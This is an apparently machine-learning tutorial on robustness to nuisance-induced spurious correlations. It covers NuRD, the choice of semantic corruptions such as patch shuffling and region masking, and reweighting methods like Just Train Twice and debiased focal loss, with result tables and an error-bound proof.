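| Task | Nuisance | Ordinary training | NuRD | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed features | The number z | 39% | 58% | 62%, using the sum |
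| Coloured digits (Colored-MNIST) | Colour | 10% | 75% | 75%, using the digit alone |
| Waterbirds, 90% version | Image border | 66% | 83% | 90%, trained without the link |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | Patches outside the lungs | 37% | 61% | |

On the example above with two mixed features, ordinary training scored exactly what the calculation predicts, and NuRD closed most of the gap between that score and the score of the best uncorrelating representation. NuRD had to find that representation during training, because adding the two features wasn't built into the network.

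In the coloured-digit task, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with it 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. The ordinary model's 10% test accuracy is what a classifier using only colour would score. NuRD matched the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the digit.

For Waterbirds, NuRD used the border of each photograph as the nuisance. The border usually shows the background and little of the bird, so nobody had to label the scenes as water or land. This requires knowing roughly where the bird is. *Nuisances via Negativa* later extended the idea to corrupted inputs. NuRD closed 17 points of the 24-point gap between ordinary training and the reference model. The border shows only part of the scene, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

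The X-ray task combined two collections of images. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one collection and 90% of the healthy cases from the other, and the test set reversed this. Scanners and procedures leave traces over the whole image, so patches outside the lungs can reveal the collection without showing the disease. NuRD raised accuracy from well below chance to 61%, which is a large improvement in robustness but still far from good enough for a diagnosis.

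The generative version also had failures, because it is only as good as the model that produces the inputs. If that model generates a blurred or ambiguous bird in a forest for the label "waterbird", the classifier learns from an image that no longer matches its label. The model also has the fewest examples of the rare combinations, which matter most for the correction. McConnell uses reweighting in later work, as do Gandrakota and colleagues.

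### How much of the nuisance the penalty removes

The theorems assume that the penalty reaches zero, which it rarely does in practice. McConnell studied the consequences in meta-learning, where a model learns from many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. The tasks were variants of the two-feature problem with a stronger label signal. With a single task, a learned representation did as well on shifted data as the ideal sum. With many tasks, giving the model extra facts about each task improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data. This drop disappeared when McConnell replaced the learned representation with the ideal sum, which suggests that traces of the nuisance in the learned representation caused it. Giving the critic the same facts also solved the problem.

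Even a perfect critic can fail to provide a useful gradient for removing a nuisance. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a representation in which one component is a·z, where z is the nuisance, either −1 or 1, and a is a positive number. A perfect critic can recover z from the component's sign, however small a is. The mutual information therefore stays at log 2 until a is exactly zero, and its gradient does not push the network to make a smaller. Yu and colleagues add random noise to the representation before it reaches the critic, which makes z harder to recover when a is small. With the noise, all ten of their training runs brought the component's two values close together, compared with four of ten without it.

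They also compared penalties on the original version of Waterbirds. Each method learned a 64-dimensional representation from the features of a frozen ResNet-50. To measure how much background information remained, they trained a separate small network to predict the background from the representation. The leakage score is 0 if that network does no better than chance and 50 if it separates the backgrounds perfectly.

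| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Background leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6% | 37.4 |
| f-DIME, a critic-based penalty | 71.4% | 34.5 |
| MINE, a critic-based penalty | 70.9% | 22.2 |
| Critic with added noise | 71.7% | 9.2 |
| HSIC, a dependence measure that needs no critic | 73.1% | 15.4 |

The noise removed much more of the background information than the other critic-based penalties did, but it hardly changed worst-group accuracy. f-DIME left almost all of that information in place, and its worst-group accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. One plausible reason is that the fixed features limited how well any method could recognize the birds. Another is that a classifier can give little weight to background information in its representation, in which case removing it changes few predictions.

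## Choosing a corruption that removes the right information

A biased model trained on corrupted inputs is useful only if the corruption removes the semantic features and keeps the nuisances.

### Two requirements

A corruption is a transformation T(x) of the input, which may involve chance, such as a random order for the squares of a photograph. Puli, Joshi and colleagues call it a semantic corruption if, in every distribution of the nuisance-varying family,

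T(x) ⊥ x* | z

This means T(x) is independent of the semantic features given the nuisance. In Waterbirds, someone who already knows the background learns nothing more about the bird from the corrupted image. The condition has to include "given the nuisance" because, in the training data, a lake suggests a waterbird. Without that phrase, a corruption that removed the bird completely and kept only the lake would fail the condition.

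A blank image satisfies this definition, since a constant is independent of everything. But a model trained on blank images can learn only how common each label is. In the 90% version of Waterbirds, it would give "waterbird" a probability of 50% for every image, while the probability given the background is 90% or 10%. Every weight p(y)/p(y | T(x)) would then equal 1, so weighted training would be the same as ordinary training.

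A useful corruption therefore has to meet a second requirement in the training distribution:

y ⊥ z | T(x)

Once the corrupted image is known, knowing the nuisance as well must not help predict the label. The blank image fails this requirement because knowing the background would still change the prediction. An unaltered photograph that shows the background clearly meets this requirement but fails the first.

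A corruption that meets both requirements is as good as a record of the nuisance. The semantic features and the nuisance account for everything the image reveals about the label, so the first requirement gives p(y | T(x), z) = p(y | z). The second gives p(y | T(x), z) = p(y | T(x)). Therefore

p(y | T(x)) = p(y | z)

and the biased model produces exactly the weights that nuisance labels would have produced. Real corruptions only come close, and the remaining mismatch limits how accurate the correction can be.

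### Six corruptions

Puli, Joshi and colleagues describe four corruptions for images and two for natural language inference. Their images were 224 pixels wide. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither.

| Corruption | Procedure | Parameter and tested values | Assumption about the semantic features |
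|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling | Cut the image into squares and reorder them at random | Side of a square: 7, 14, 28 or 56 pixels | They depend on how the parts of the image fit together |
| N-gram shuffling | Cut a sentence into runs of n words and reorder them at random | n: 1, 2, 3 or 4 | They depend on word order |
| Region masking | Replace a central square with a constant | Side of the square: 112, 140, 168 or 196 pixels | They lie inside the square |
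| Premise masking | Delete the premise and keep the hypothesis | None | They cannot be found without the premise |
| Frequency filtering | Remove gradual changes in brightness across the image | Filter size: 112, 140, 168 or 196 | They are large and smooth |
| Intensity filtering | Set bright pixels to zero | Brightness threshold: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 | They are bright |

### Shuffling images and sentences

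Shuffling is suitable when the semantic feature depends on how the parts are arranged and the nuisance is visible in the parts themselves. Puli, Joshi and colleagues give an artificial example in which shuffling meets both requirements exactly. The label y is 1, 2 or 3, equally often. The nuisance z follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean D·y, where D differs between settings. The input has three coordinates, all equal to z except coordinate y, which equals −z. If z is 2 and y is 1, the input is (−2, 2, 2). The semantic feature is the position of the coordinate that equals −z.

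If z is 2, shuffling the coordinates at random gives (−2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2) or (2, 2, −2), each with probability one third, wherever the reversed coordinate started. The shuffled input is therefore independent of the semantic feature given z, as the definition requires. The second requirement also holds. The coordinates add up to z in any order, so the shuffled input determines z, and knowing z as well adds no information about the label.

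With D = 1, the best biased model gives label 2 a probability of 45% and the other labels 27% each for any shuffled version of (−2, 2, 2). Label 2 gets the highest probability because z averages 2 for that label. Before shuffling, the input was enough to determine that the label was 1.

Photographs fit this pattern less well. Researchers can test how well local traces of a nuisance survive shuffling by training a network to predict the nuisance itself. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large collections an image came from, a task similar to telling which hospital took an X-ray. Accuracy was 82.0% on the original images, against 33.3% by chance. Shuffling squares 16 pixels wide hardly lowered it, but shuffling individual pixels reduced it to 52.2%.

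Shuffling smaller squares can also remove some of the nuisance information, even when the squares are still larger than a pixel. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), classifiers identified the AI system that generated an image with 99.43% accuracy when the shuffled squares were 32 pixels wide and 92.49% accuracy when they were 8 pixels wide.

Patch shuffling fails if the semantic features are small enough to fit inside a patch, as a beak might be. Texture recognition is an extreme case, because shuffling removes the overall scene and leaves the fine detail that defines the label. *Patch and Shuffle* (2025) uses shuffling for this reason to improve a texture classifier for cement-based construction. A biased model trained on the shuffled images would learn the semantic features.

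Shuffling also fails if the nuisance depends on arrangement, such as a dog that often appears beside cows. Puli, Joshi and colleagues built another example by surrounding a handwritten digit with coloured squares. The colour of each square depended on both the digit and the square's position, so shuffling scrambled the nuisance, while masking the digit left it intact.

N-gram shuffling applies the same idea to text. The sentence "Jon speaks but Bob does not" supports the hypothesis "Jon speaks". Reordering its words can produce "Bob speaks but Jon does not", which contradicts the hypothesis. Shuffling doesn't change how many words the premise and hypothesis share or whether either contains a negation, and both can be nuisances in this task. Shuffling longer runs of words preserves more of the meaning, so n = 1 is the strongest setting.

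Word order matters less in many language tasks than this example suggests. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that classifiers based on the language model BERT had labelled correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. They then tested the classifiers again without retraining them, on tasks where chance accuracy was 50%.

| Task | Still correct, single words shuffled | Still correct, runs of three words shuffled |
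|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 51% | 56% |
| Does the hypothesis follow from the premise? | 76% | 85% |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 84% | 91% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89% | 95% |

N-gram shuffling fails for sentiment classification because a single word such as "thrilling" is often enough to identify the sentiment. The 76% for inference is harder to interpret because the classifiers may have used word overlap, which the corruption is supposed to preserve, or recovered some of the meaning from the words alone.

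Newer models can also extract a lot from disordered text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) had language models read the answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning. Accuracy was still 62–90% after the reasoning's words were shuffled, but below 3% when random words replaced them. Shuffling removes only the information carried by word order, so it is a poor choice when the words themselves determine the label.

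### Masking part of the input

Another artificial example shows when deleting part of an input is enough. Two fair coins, a and b, each give 0 or 1. The label y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The nuisance z is a positive random number whose distribution depends on y in a way that differs between settings. The input has two coordinates, (2a − 1)z and (2b − 1)z, so both have size z and their signs give the values of a and b. The semantic feature is whether the signs differ. For example, if z is 2, a is 0 and b is 1, the input is (−2, 2) and the label is 1.

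Replacing the first coordinate with zero turns this input into (0, 2). Each label arises in two equally likely ways, one with b = 0 and one with b = 1, so b is independent of y. Because z depends only on y and on chance unrelated to the coins, b is also independent of y and z together. Given z, the remaining coordinate is therefore z or −z with equal probability, whatever the label, so the first requirement holds. The absolute value of that coordinate is z, so the masked input determines the nuisance and the second requirement also holds.

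The example works because neither coin alone is informative about the label. If the label were 1 only when both coins were 1, b = 0 would imply that the label was 0, so masking the first coordinate would leave semantic information behind.

Region masking assumes that the semantic features are in a known part of the image and that traces of the nuisance extend beyond it. Detecting cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, suits this method because the heart lies near the centre of a chest X-ray, while scanners affect the whole image. In the experiments by Puli, Joshi and colleagues, the mask had to be more than 154 pixels wide to hide the heart. The largest mask was 196 pixels wide and left a 14-pixel border, which made up 23% of the image's area.

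A network can use even a small part of an X-ray to predict a diagnosis for the wrong reasons. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on X-rays after covering a rectangle around the lungs. For pneumonia, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.74. AUC is the probability that an image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it, so chance is 0.5. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60, so the masked images contained predictive information beyond those three variables.

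The same experiments show how a mask can leave semantic information behind. Removing only the lungs left the heart visible. A radiology resident who examined a sample of images with the lungs or the rectangle around them removed identified 2 of 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart. The resident also had difficulty with the full images, so the missed cases are only weak evidence that the masks removed every sign of disease.

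Masks that follow an organ's outline can also reveal the label through the shape and size of the hole. Sourget and colleagues showed this with photographs of the eye in which the network saw only the optic disc, the area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When they slightly enlarged the visible area only in images with glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0. For cardiomegaly, a mask cut exactly around the heart, or a rectangle fitted to each heart, would reveal the heart's size, which is the semantic feature. Using one fixed square for every image avoids this.

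The square also has to be large enough to hide the disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines a chest region by outlining the lungs and heart and widening the outline slightly, then compares this region with areas that radiologists had marked as abnormal. On average, 96–99% of the marked area fell inside the region, depending on the dataset, so a fixed square that covers the region in nearly every image should hide most visible disease.

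But a larger mask hides more nuisances. Sourget and colleagues found that a network used pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, although pacemakers do not enlarge the heart. A mask over the whole chest would usually cover the pacemaker too, so the biased model could not learn this shortcut. At the other extreme, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) classifies only blank pieces of background. These pieces contain no semantic features, but they also exclude nuisances such as pacemakers.

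Premise masking resembles the coin example, since the correct answer should depend on comparing two sentences. The hypothesis "Bob sat" contradicts the premise "Alice sat while Bob stood", but you can't tell that from the hypothesis alone. If a model can still predict the answer from hypotheses alone, it is probably using patterns in how people or programs wrote them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the strongest signs of contradiction for such a model.

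These habits are strong enough to bias a model trained on them. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier given only human-written hypotheses chose the right one of three answers 72% of the time. The same classifier scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, so replacing human writers with a language model did not remove the problem.

Premise masking fails for nuisances that involve both sentences, such as the number of words they share, whereas n-gram shuffling preserves them. Premise masking also leaves semantic information behind if the hypothesis is true or false regardless of the premise, as with "A triangle has three sides".

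### Filtering by frequency or brightness

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the image, while high-frequency waves describe edges and fine texture. In an X-ray, the heart is a large bright area with little variation inside it, which puts much of its signal in the low frequencies. Puli, Joshi and colleagues found that removing the 56 lowest frequencies visibly disrupted the heart's appearance.

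This filter preserves fine-grained traces of a scanner. In the experiment on image collections, Zeng and colleagues could still identify the source of 79.2% of images from high frequencies alone and 70.4% from low frequencies alone. Filtering fails if the nuisance is a gradual change, such as one scanner producing brighter images overall. It can also leave the edge of the heart visible, because a sharp edge contains high frequencies.

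Intensity filtering removes the heart because it is bright. In examples from Puli, Joshi and colleagues, the heart looks disrupted once all pixels above 40% brightness are set to zero. The method is unsuitable when the nuisance is also bright, as with scanners that show the air in the lungs as white. The removed pixels can also leave a dark hole in the shape of the heart. Of the four image corruptions, intensity filtering was the most sensitive to its parameter. On X-rays, two of the four thresholds produced a final model less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way.

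Random noise can sometimes work as the corruption because it obscures small features more than large ones. If the lake in the background covers 10,000 pixels and a bird's foot covers 100, averaging over the lake reduces the noise ten times as much as averaging over the foot. Moderate noise can therefore hide the foot while leaving the colour of the lake detectable. This depends on the nuisance covering more of the image than the semantic features do, which the method does not guarantee.

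### Testing for leakage

Since a network may detect features that people miss, Puli, Joshi and colleagues measured how much information about the bird remained after patch shuffling. They built training and test sets from Waterbirds in which the kind of bird was independent of the background. The background could not help predict the label, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from the bird. They then trained a classifier for each patch size.

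| Image | Accuracy | Share of the above-chance accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 86% | 100% |
| 112-pixel squares | 76% | 72% |
| 56-pixel squares | 73% | 64% |
| 28-pixel squares | 64% | 39% |
| 14-pixel squares | 58% | 22% |
| 7-pixel squares | 57% | 19% |

The classifier scores 86% on the birds when nothing is hidden. Squares of 28 pixels still contain a substantial part of the information that identifies the birds. Squares of 7 pixels contain little of it, but the result is still slightly above chance, so the corruption does not fully meet the first requirement. Feather colours or small beaks may explain the remaining difference. Reducing the squares from 14 to 7 pixels brings the result only one point closer to chance and may destroy more of the background.

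A blank image would also give low accuracy in this test, so a second measurement is necessary. On the original data, where 90% of birds appear on the matching background, biased models trained on squares smaller than 28 pixels reached at least 85% accuracy. A model that used only the background would reach 90%. Because the birds alone give 57–58% at these sizes, most of the 85% must come from the background. High accuracy on the original data is not enough by itself either, because a whole photograph would also give it.

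The first measurement requires data in which the nuisance and the label are independent, so someone must record the nuisance for a sample of images in order to balance or weight the sample. The sample can be much smaller than the training set, but it must be large enough for both training and testing. With 400 test images, the standard error for an accuracy near 50% is 2.5 points, so 57% would be distinguishable from chance but 52% would not.

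Balancing the sample for one nuisance does not remove the others. If waterbirds were also photographed with better cameras, accuracy above 50% might come from differences in image quality, and the test would overstate how much information about the bird remained after corruption.

The test can also understate leakage if the classifier handles shuffled images poorly. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that classifying them was very hard for some network designs and almost trivial for others. The leakage test should therefore use the same design as the biased model. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where unrelated squares meet, and these may distract a network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) isolates this effect by copying only the edges from a shuffled image onto the original. If accuracy also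 falls on those images, the loss of arrangement is not the only reason for a low score on shuffled images.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down what defines the label, and whether it depends on arrangement, position, scale, brightness or word order. This determines which corruptions are worth trying.
2. List the likely nuisances and reject any corruption that would remove them. A suspected pacemaker rules out a mask over the whole chest, and a suspected dog rules out small shuffled squares.
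3. Try several strengths, from mild to severe, and keep the shape and size of any mask the same for every image.
4. If nuisance labels are available for a sample, run the leakage test with the same network design as the biased model. Keep the settings whose accuracy is close to chance.
5. Among those, choose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the original training distribution, because it preserves the most information about the nuisance.
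6. If there are too few nuisance labels for a leakage test, compare the final models on validation data, and include a version without any corruption.

The validation data in the last step must not repeat the pairing found in the training data, or the comparison would favour a corruption that corrects nothing. Puli, Joshi and colleagues used balanced or reweighted validation data for Waterbirds, and a small sample resembling the test data for one of their language experiments.

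If no single corruption preserves all the likely nuisances, a biased model can receive two corrupted versions of each input. For example, a shuffled X-ray and a masked one together preserve the fine texture of the chest and the layout of the border. But the model also receives any semantic information that survives in either version, so the leakage test should use both versions together. Applying one corruption on top of another instead removes more of both the semantic features and the nuisance.

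## Training a second model with the help of the biased one

A biased model trained on corrupted inputs is not itself a useful classifier. It shows which training examples the nuisance predicts well, so that a second model can learn mainly from the others. Puli, Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to four existing methods, which share a recipe:

1. Corrupt every training input and train a biased model to predict the original label from T(x).
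2. For each example, compute b, the probability that the biased model gives to the true label.
3. Train a second model on the intact inputs, with a loss that depends on the biased model's predictions.
4. Discard the biased model. In use, the second model receives only the intact input.

Three of the methods originally build the biased model from a recorded nuisance, while Just Train Twice uses an ordinary model trained on the intact inputs. Negative data augmentation instead trains the biased model on corrupted inputs and leaves the rest of each method unchanged.

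In the formulas below, m is the second model's probability for the true label, so the ordinary loss for one example is −log m.

### Reweighting NuRD

The reweighting version of NuRD multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

loss = average of w × (−log m), where w = p(y) / p(y | T(x)) = p(y) / b

This is the weight derived earlier for a known nuisance, with T(x) in place of z. Puli, Zhang and colleagues compute and use it as follows:

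1. Compute b for each example by cross-fitting, with five parts.
2. Divide the overall frequency of each example's label by b.
3. Rescale the weights within each label so that the labels keep their original frequencies.
4. Train the second model, either multiplying each loss by its weight or drawing examples at random in proportion to their weights.

Step 3 corrects for errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common, but the waterbirds' weights add up to 60% of the total. Multiplying the waterbirds' weights by 0.5/0.6 and the landbirds' by 0.5/0.4 gives each kind half of the total weight.

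The weights are sensitive to small values of b. With equally common labels, the weight is 5 if b is 0.1 and 25 if b is 0.02. Puli, Zhang and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to be overconfident, which makes b too small when the biased model is wrong. To reduce this problem, they suggest using training losses that encourage accurate probabilities or averaging several networks.

The original NuRD also penalizes information about the nuisance in the representation. Puli, Joshi and colleagues omit this penalty when they use corruptions. They argue that T(x) is computed from the image and unrelated random noise, so it adds no information about the label once the image is known. Extending this argument to the nuisance itself also requires assuming that the semantic features are recoverable from the image. The earlier example with two mixed features violates this assumption, and weighting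 alone left the classifier in that example worse than chance.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice uses only whether the first model's answer is right. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, collect the training examples that the first model misclassifies into an error set, E. The second model then minimizes

λ × (sum of −log m over E) + (sum of −log m over all other examples)

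In practice, each epoch (a pass through the training data) includes λ copies of every example in E and one copy of every other example. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training.

With a semantic corruption, E contains the examples whose corrupted versions the first model misclassifies. If that model predicted from the background alone, E would contain exactly the Waterbirds images that break the pairing. The error set in the original method, which uses intact images, was much less clean. The shares that Liu and colleagues report imply roughly these numbers:

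| Group | Training images | In the error set | Count after repeating the error set 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background helps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model misses them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data. Repeating these images still improves the second model, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

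The table shows a possible reason. After repetition, about 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds are on water, compared with 95% and 5% before, so the background is a much weaker clue. Without the extra waterbirds on water, most waterbirds in the repeated data would be on land.

The particular images in the error set matter less than how many come from each group. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Keeping the set fixed for long enough did matter. Updating it from the second model's mistakes every 10 epochs gave 77.1%, while updating every 50 epochs gave 88.6%.

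### Product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, combine the two models' predictions during training. If the biased model gives label k the probability b_k and the second model gives it m_k, the combined probability is

c_k = b_k m_k / Σ_j b_j m_j

The second model is trained to minimize −log c_y, where y is the true label. If the biased model is certain of the right answer, c_y is 1 and the example has no effect on the second model. If the biased model gives every label the same probability, the combined prediction equals the second model's own, and training proceeds as usual.

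The denominator is essential. An appendix by Puli, Joshi and colleagues prints the objective as the sum log b_y + log m_y, without it. Let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the second model's parameters, on which the biased model's predictions do not depend. Then

∇(log b_y + log m_y) = ∇ log m_y

∇ log c_y = ∇ log m_y − ∇ log Σ_j b_j m_j

The first line is equivalent to ordinary training, whatever the biased model predicts. In the second line, the biased model affects the gradient through the last term, which comes from the denominator, so an implementation needs to use the normalized product.

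For the duck pasted onto a forest, the combined prediction should match the training distribution's odds of one to three for "waterbird". The biased model already contributes odds of one to nine from the forest, so the second model has to learn the remaining factor of three to one, which is the evidence from the bird alone.

### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also propose a method that turns the biased model's prediction directly into a weight:

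loss = average of (1 − b)^γ × (−log m)

The better the biased model does on an example, the less that example counts. The parameter γ controls the strength of this effect, and γ = 0 gives ordinary training. The weight never exceeds 1, so a single example with a very small b cannot dominate training. With γ = 2, reducing b from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the weight from 0.81 to 0.96, whereas the NuRD weight rises fivefold.

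A larger γ can improve robustness but reduce accuracy on familiar data. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this on natural language inference, using a biased model built from known shortcuts such as word overlap. The HANS test set contains sentence pairs designed so that these shortcuts fail.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% |
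| γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| γ = 3 | 82.8% | 72.0% |

They used γ = 2 by default and chose γ = 3 by tuning on the test set, so the last HANS result is probably optimistic.

### Comparing the methods on two images

Suppose that both kinds of bird are equally common and 90% of each appear on the matching background. A biased model that uses only the background gives the true label a probability of 0.9 for a training image of a waterbird on a lake (aligned with the usual pairing) and 0.1 for one of a waterbird in a forest (unaligned).

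The last two columns below apply the weights to 100 images with the same 90% pairing:

| Method | Aligned, b = 0.9 | Unaligned, b = 0.1 | Ratio | Share of total weight on unaligned images | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| Reweighting NuRD | 0.56 | 5 | 9 | 50% | 36 |
| Just Train Twice, λ = 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 92% | 12 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 | 90% | 12 |

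The ratio between the weights matters more than their size, since multiplying them all by the same number only rescales the loss. Higher ratios make training depend more heavily on a few images, as the effective sample sizes show.

Product of experts does not give each example a fixed weight, because its effect on an example also depends on the second model's current prediction. We can instead compare its gradients with those of ordinary training. A network computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient for the true label's score has size 1 − m in ordinary training and 1 − c_y in product of experts.

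| Second model's probability for the true label | Ordinary training, either image | Product of experts, aligned | Product of experts, unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.5 |

When the second model is undecided, c_y is 0.9 for the aligned image and 0.1 for the unaligned one, so the unaligned image has nine times the effect, as in NuRD. Once the second model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on both images, the ratio rises to about 41, because the aligned image has almost no effect left while the unaligned one still has a combined probability of only 0.5.

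### Which methods target the nuisance-randomized distribution

Reweighting NuRD directly targets the nuisance-randomized distribution, and reaches it if the biased model's probabilities equal p(y | z).

The other weighting methods move the data in that direction but may correct too little or too much. Puli, Zhang and colleagues note that their theory does not depend on the exact frequency of each nuisance value, as long as every value remains possible, so we can judge these methods by whether they make the label and the nuisance independent. If the label and nuisance agree in a share ρ of each class, independence requires an unaligned image to count ρ/(1 − ρ) times as much as an aligned one. That is nine times in the 90% version of Waterbirds and 19 times in the original.

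With a perfect error set, Just Train Twice would therefore need λ = 19 on the original data. Setting λ to 100 would reverse the pairing by putting most of the weight on birds against the wrong background. The actual error set contained many aligned images, so λ = 100 left a weak version of the original pairing. A cleaner error set obtained using a corruption may need a different λ.

Debiased focal loss with γ = 1 makes label and nuisance independent when there are two labels and the biased model's probabilities are correct. Within each background, a label's weighted share is p(y | z) × (1 − p(y | z)), which is the same for both labels. With γ = 2, the loss overcorrects in the example above, putting 90% of the weight on unaligned images. The difference may be small in practice. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues cite another group's method that is equivalent to γ = 1 and scored 69.2% on HANS,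 almost the same as their own result with γ = 2. However, that task has three labels, so γ = 1 does not guarantee independence there.

Product of experts does not create a new training distribution, but its ideal solution is closely related to the same target. If the biased model gives p(y | z) and the second model is flexible enough, the second model learns

m_k ∝ p_⊥(k | x) / p(k)

When the labels are equally common, the second model's prediction is the one NuRD aims for. In the original Waterbirds data, 77% of the training images show landbirds, but the second model treats the two classes as equally common. Multiplying its probabilities by the label frequencies and rescaling them to add up to 1 would correct this.

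### Practical settings

Memorization by the biased model, which NuRD avoids through cross-fitting, is also a problem for the other methods. If b is near 1 for every training example, Just Train Twice finds no mistakes, and the other two methods give the second model almost nothing to learn from. Just Train Twice therefore stops training the first model early. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and that much shorter or longer training made the error set less informative.

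Puli, Joshi and colleagues used these settings with corruptions:

| Method and task | Biased model | Second model | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting NuRD, Waterbirds | 20 epochs | 20 epochs | Set by the weights |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 60 epochs | Up to 300 epochs | λ = 100 |
| Just Train Twice, language inference | 2 or 3 epochs | Up to 5 epochs | λ = 6 |
| Product of experts and debiased focal loss, language inference | 3 epochs, alongside the second model | 3 epochs | γ = 2 for the focal loss |

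The second model's training also needs limits, because a large network can eventually fit every training example however the examples are weighted. For Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty on large parameters with strength 1, whereas the best settings for ordinary training were a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty strength of 0.0001.

They chose these values by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Choosing by average accuracy instead reduced worst-group test accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%. A small validation set of 119 labelled images still gave 86.9%, but with about half as many images the result fell to 76.0%.

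Product of experts and debiased focal loss can train both models at the same time. The biased model learns from its own ordinary loss, and the adjusted loss must update only the second model. Otherwise, training could reduce the focal loss simply by raising b towards 1, which would shrink every weight. If the models share components, such as the part of a language model that represents words, the biased model's loss must not update them, or the second model would inherit features that exploit the nuisance. Training the biased model first and then freezing it avoids both problems.

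These two methods can also use several biased models, such as one for each corruption. Product of experts multiplies all their probabilities by the second model's, while debiased focal loss averages their scores before computing the weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues combined a model that used only the hypothesis with one that used word overlap and similar shortcuts. Joint product of experts raised accuracy from 61.9% to 68.0% on HANS, and from 77.6% to 78.6% on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. With the hypothesis-only model as the sole biased model, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.4%.

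Multiplying the probabilities from several biased models can count the same nuisance twice. If a shuffled image and a masked image both show the lake, and each biased model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, their normalized product is about 0.99. This makes the correction too strong, so corruptions that preserve the same nuisance are better combined as inputs to a single biased model.

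## How errors reach the final model

Real corruptions leave some semantic information in the input and remove some of the nuisance information, so the second model trains on a distribution that differs from the nuisance-randomized one. Even exact weights can fail if few examples break the usual pairing of nuisance and label, or if the network is flexible enough to fit all its training data regardless of the weights.

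### A bound on the error

Let p_tr be the training distribution and δ the corruption's own randomness, such as the order of shuffled squares. Weighting with a corruption produces the distribution

p_T(y, x) = p_tr(y, x) × average over δ of p(y) / p_tr(y | T(x, δ))

Puli, Joshi and colleagues measure how far this is from p_⊥ by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all pairs of label and input. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. Half of it is the most by which any classifier's accuracy can differ between the two. They prove that

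‖p_⊥ − p_T‖₁ ≤ m × ε

m² = average of 1 / p_tr(y | T(x))²

ε² = average of [p_tr(y | T(x)) − p_tr(y | z)]²

Both averages are taken under p_⊥. The number m is large when the biased model gives some true labels a very low probability, because those examples then get very large weights. The number ε is the typical gap between the biased model's prediction and the prediction from the nuisance itself.

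The proof has four steps:

1. Both distributions are weighted versions of the training distribution. For a given y, z and x, their weights differ by p(y)/p_tr(y | z) − p(y)/p_tr(y | T), which equals p(y)/p_tr(y | z) × [p_tr(y | T) − p_tr(y | z)]/p_tr(y | T).
2. Multiplying p_tr(y, z, x) by p(y)/p_tr(y | z) gives p_⊥(y, z, x). The difference between the two distributions is therefore p_⊥(y, z, x) × [p_tr(y | T) − p_tr(y | z)]/p_tr(y | T), summed over z and averaged over δ.
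3. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The L1 distance is therefore at most the average, under p_⊥, of |p_tr(y | T) − p_tr(y | z)|/p_tr(y | T).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, which are m and ε.

If the corruption meets both requirements described earlier, the two predictions are equal, ε is zero, and p_T equals p_⊥.

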